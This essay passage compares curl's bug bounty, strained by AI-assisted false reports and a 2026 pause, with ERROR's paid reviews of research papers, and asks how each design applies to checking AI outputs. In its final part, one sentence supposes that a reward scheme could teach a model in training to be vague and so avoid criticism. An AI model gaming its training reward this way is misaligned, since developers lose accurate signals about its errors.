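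### When the reports are good

A true report takes longer to deal with than a false one. Stenberg says that after verifying a claim and assessing its importance, the team has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, publish a detailed advisory, and keep in touch with the person who reported it.

Suppose *N* reports arrive each week, each takes *h* hours to check, a share *v* are real, and each real one takes a further *r* hours to repair and announce. The weekly workload is

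N × (h + v × r)

If checking a report takes 4 hours and repairing a real error takes 20 (both figures are illustrative), the early 2025 rate of two reports a week, 5% of them real, requires 2 × (4 + 0.05 × 20) = 10 hours of work a week. Seven reports a week, 15% of them real, require 7 × (4 + 0.15 × 20) = 49 hours. Filtering out every false report would still leave about 25 hours, more than twice the early 2025 total. A sponsor can therefore eliminate fabricated critiques and still have more criticism than it can use.

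By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The project then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*.

The maintainers used the time to rest, review other people's proposed improvements and fill gaps in the documentation. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely. The maintainers' relief also suggests that dealing with reports makes a team neglect other work, which the formula leaves out.

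Several other open-source projects took a break too. When Stenberg asked on social media whether others were seeing the same increase, people from more than 25 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. This was an informal poll, and people with the problem were probably more likely to answer. OpenAI instead raised its bounties in November, but it can hire people to read the reports. Curl's maintainers asked the companies that depend on it to fund more developers, but the July pause brought in no new support contracts.

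### ERROR: paying for the review

Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue in *ERЯOR* that most errors in research papers come to light by coincidence, because peer review isn't designed to catch them and finding them is rarely rewarded. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, co-founded ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) to change this. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page describes it as modelled on the technology industry's bug bounties.

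ERROR began with highly cited psychology papers. Its reviewers look for mistakes in data, code, statistical analyses and citations, or in how the authors interpret them. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) and Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describe the payments:

- A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper.
- The reviewer also earns a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors are. A mistake that leads to a major correction or a retraction earns more than a small one.
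- The authors receive 250 francs for taking part and sharing their data.
- They receive another 250 francs if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

At the full fee, a flawless paper costs ERROR 1,500 francs and a disastrous one 3,750. The programme has 250,000 francs to cover about 100 papers over four years, or about 2,500 each. If every paper were disastrous, the money would cover only 66.

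Reviewers earn at least $285 even if they find no errors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. This guaranteed pay removes the main reason to invent an error. But the largest possible bonus is two and a half times the fee, so a reviewer can still gain by exaggerating a modest error.

ERROR pays authors to cooperate because the reviewer needs the data and code behind a paper, and often only the authors can supply them. Authors take a risk by cooperating, because ERROR publishes the result. The extra 250 francs for authors whose work holds up also gives them a small reason to dispute the reviewer's findings, though most would probably care more about their reputation. Elson told Pesquisa FAPESP that a clean report could help authors by showing that someone had checked their work. Even so, ERROR had selected two papers whose authors declined.

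By July 2025, ERROR had published four full reviews, one of which found a major error that affected a core conclusion of the paper. The organisers gave these figures in comments that a statistics blog published as *The ERROR project*. With so few reviews, the true share of papers with such errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The organisers also acknowledged that the need for consent excludes many highly cited papers, and that the method won't work in fields where researchers share and document little. If authors who doubt their own work are more likely to refuse, ERROR will find fewer errors than it would in a random sample.

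Four reviews is also slow progress towards 100. Recruiting authors may explain some of the delay, and thoroughly checking someone else's data and code takes a long time whatever the pay.

### Who pays for a false report

| | Curl's bounty, 2019 to January 2026 | ERROR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone with a HackerOne account | An expert reviewing a paper that ERROR selected |
| Payment for finding nothing | None | A fee |
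| Who rules | Curl's security team | The organisers, who set the bonus by severity |
| Who has to cooperate | Nobody, since the code is public | The paper's authors |
| Who bears the cost of a false report | Mainly the security team | The organisers, the authors and the reviewer |

Someone with a free account and a language model could take up several hours of the curl team's time with almost no effort or risk. A false finding in ERROR also takes up the organisers' and authors' time, and the authors could lose 250 francs and some of their reputation. But the reviewer has to study the paper before reporting an error, and other researchers can read the published report and see the mistake. ERROR also controls how many reports it gets, because it commissions them.

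Because ERROR controls which papers are reviewed, it can't benefit from an outsider who happens to notice an error in a paper it didn't select. Curl accepted reports from anyone, which brought in Rogers, whom the team had never heard of before September 2025, and may well have brought in whoever found the serious flaw of October 2026. A sponsor could combine the two designs by commissioning reviews from a few critics it trusts and adding newcomers who submit one or two good reports, which is roughly how curl came to work with Rogers and Fort.

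### What carries over to AI outputs

Software flaws suit a bounty because the judge can usually reproduce them. A report can include an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run the program on that input. Some contradictions in a model's answers are just as easy to check. If a critic reports that a model gives 60% to a claim and 55% to its negation, a program can rerun both questions, add up the answers and reject a false report for a fraction of a cent. A flood of false reports would be a nuisance but would take up little human time.

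Someone has to read two prose answers to judge whether they contradict each other. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a drug is safe for adults and another that people with kidney disease should avoid it. One judge might see a dangerous contradiction, while another might see a general statement and a normal exception to it, especially if the first user had mentioned being healthy. The judge has to read both conversations and may need a doctor's advice, but a critic with a language model could produce hundreds of similar pairs in an hour. curl's maintainers had the same problem with bug reports in 2025, though they could check a report by running the code.

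Even in software, reproducing a fault doesn't show how serious it is. The 22 issues from the Trail of Bits engineer varied in severity, and the curl team treated only one as a vulnerability. A sponsor who paid the same for every real inconsistency in a chatbot's answers would probably get a similar mix of serious and minor ones, and people would have to sort them.

One of the findings from 2025 was a contradiction between a comment in curl's code, which described an argument as optional, and the code itself, which would crash without that argument. The AI tool treated this as a fault in the code, but the maintainers decided that the code was right and corrected the comment. Stenberg notes that an outdated comment can mislead such a tool into reporting false problems. A machine can easily detect that two statements disagree, but deciding which one to change took someone who knew what the code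 was for. Similarly, a developer who resolves a conflict between two of a model's answers by changing the correct one makes the model consistently wrong.

ERROR's bonus for authors would be risky to copy when training a model. ERROR selects papers that are already finished, so the bonus can't tempt authors to make them vaguer, but a model in training can still change how it writes, and the same reward could teach it to be vague.

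The commissioned review is easier to apply to AI outputs, and in one respect it would work better there than in science. A developer doesn't need an author's consent, so it can choose answers at random and pay reviewers to check each one. If they check 400 answers and find serious errors in 40, the share of answers with serious errors that such reviewers can detect is probably between 7% and 13%. The developer can then retrain the model, have 400 new answers reviewed, and compare the rates. Curl's 87 vulnerabilities can't be converted to such a rate, because nobody knows how much code the bounty hunters read without finding anything.
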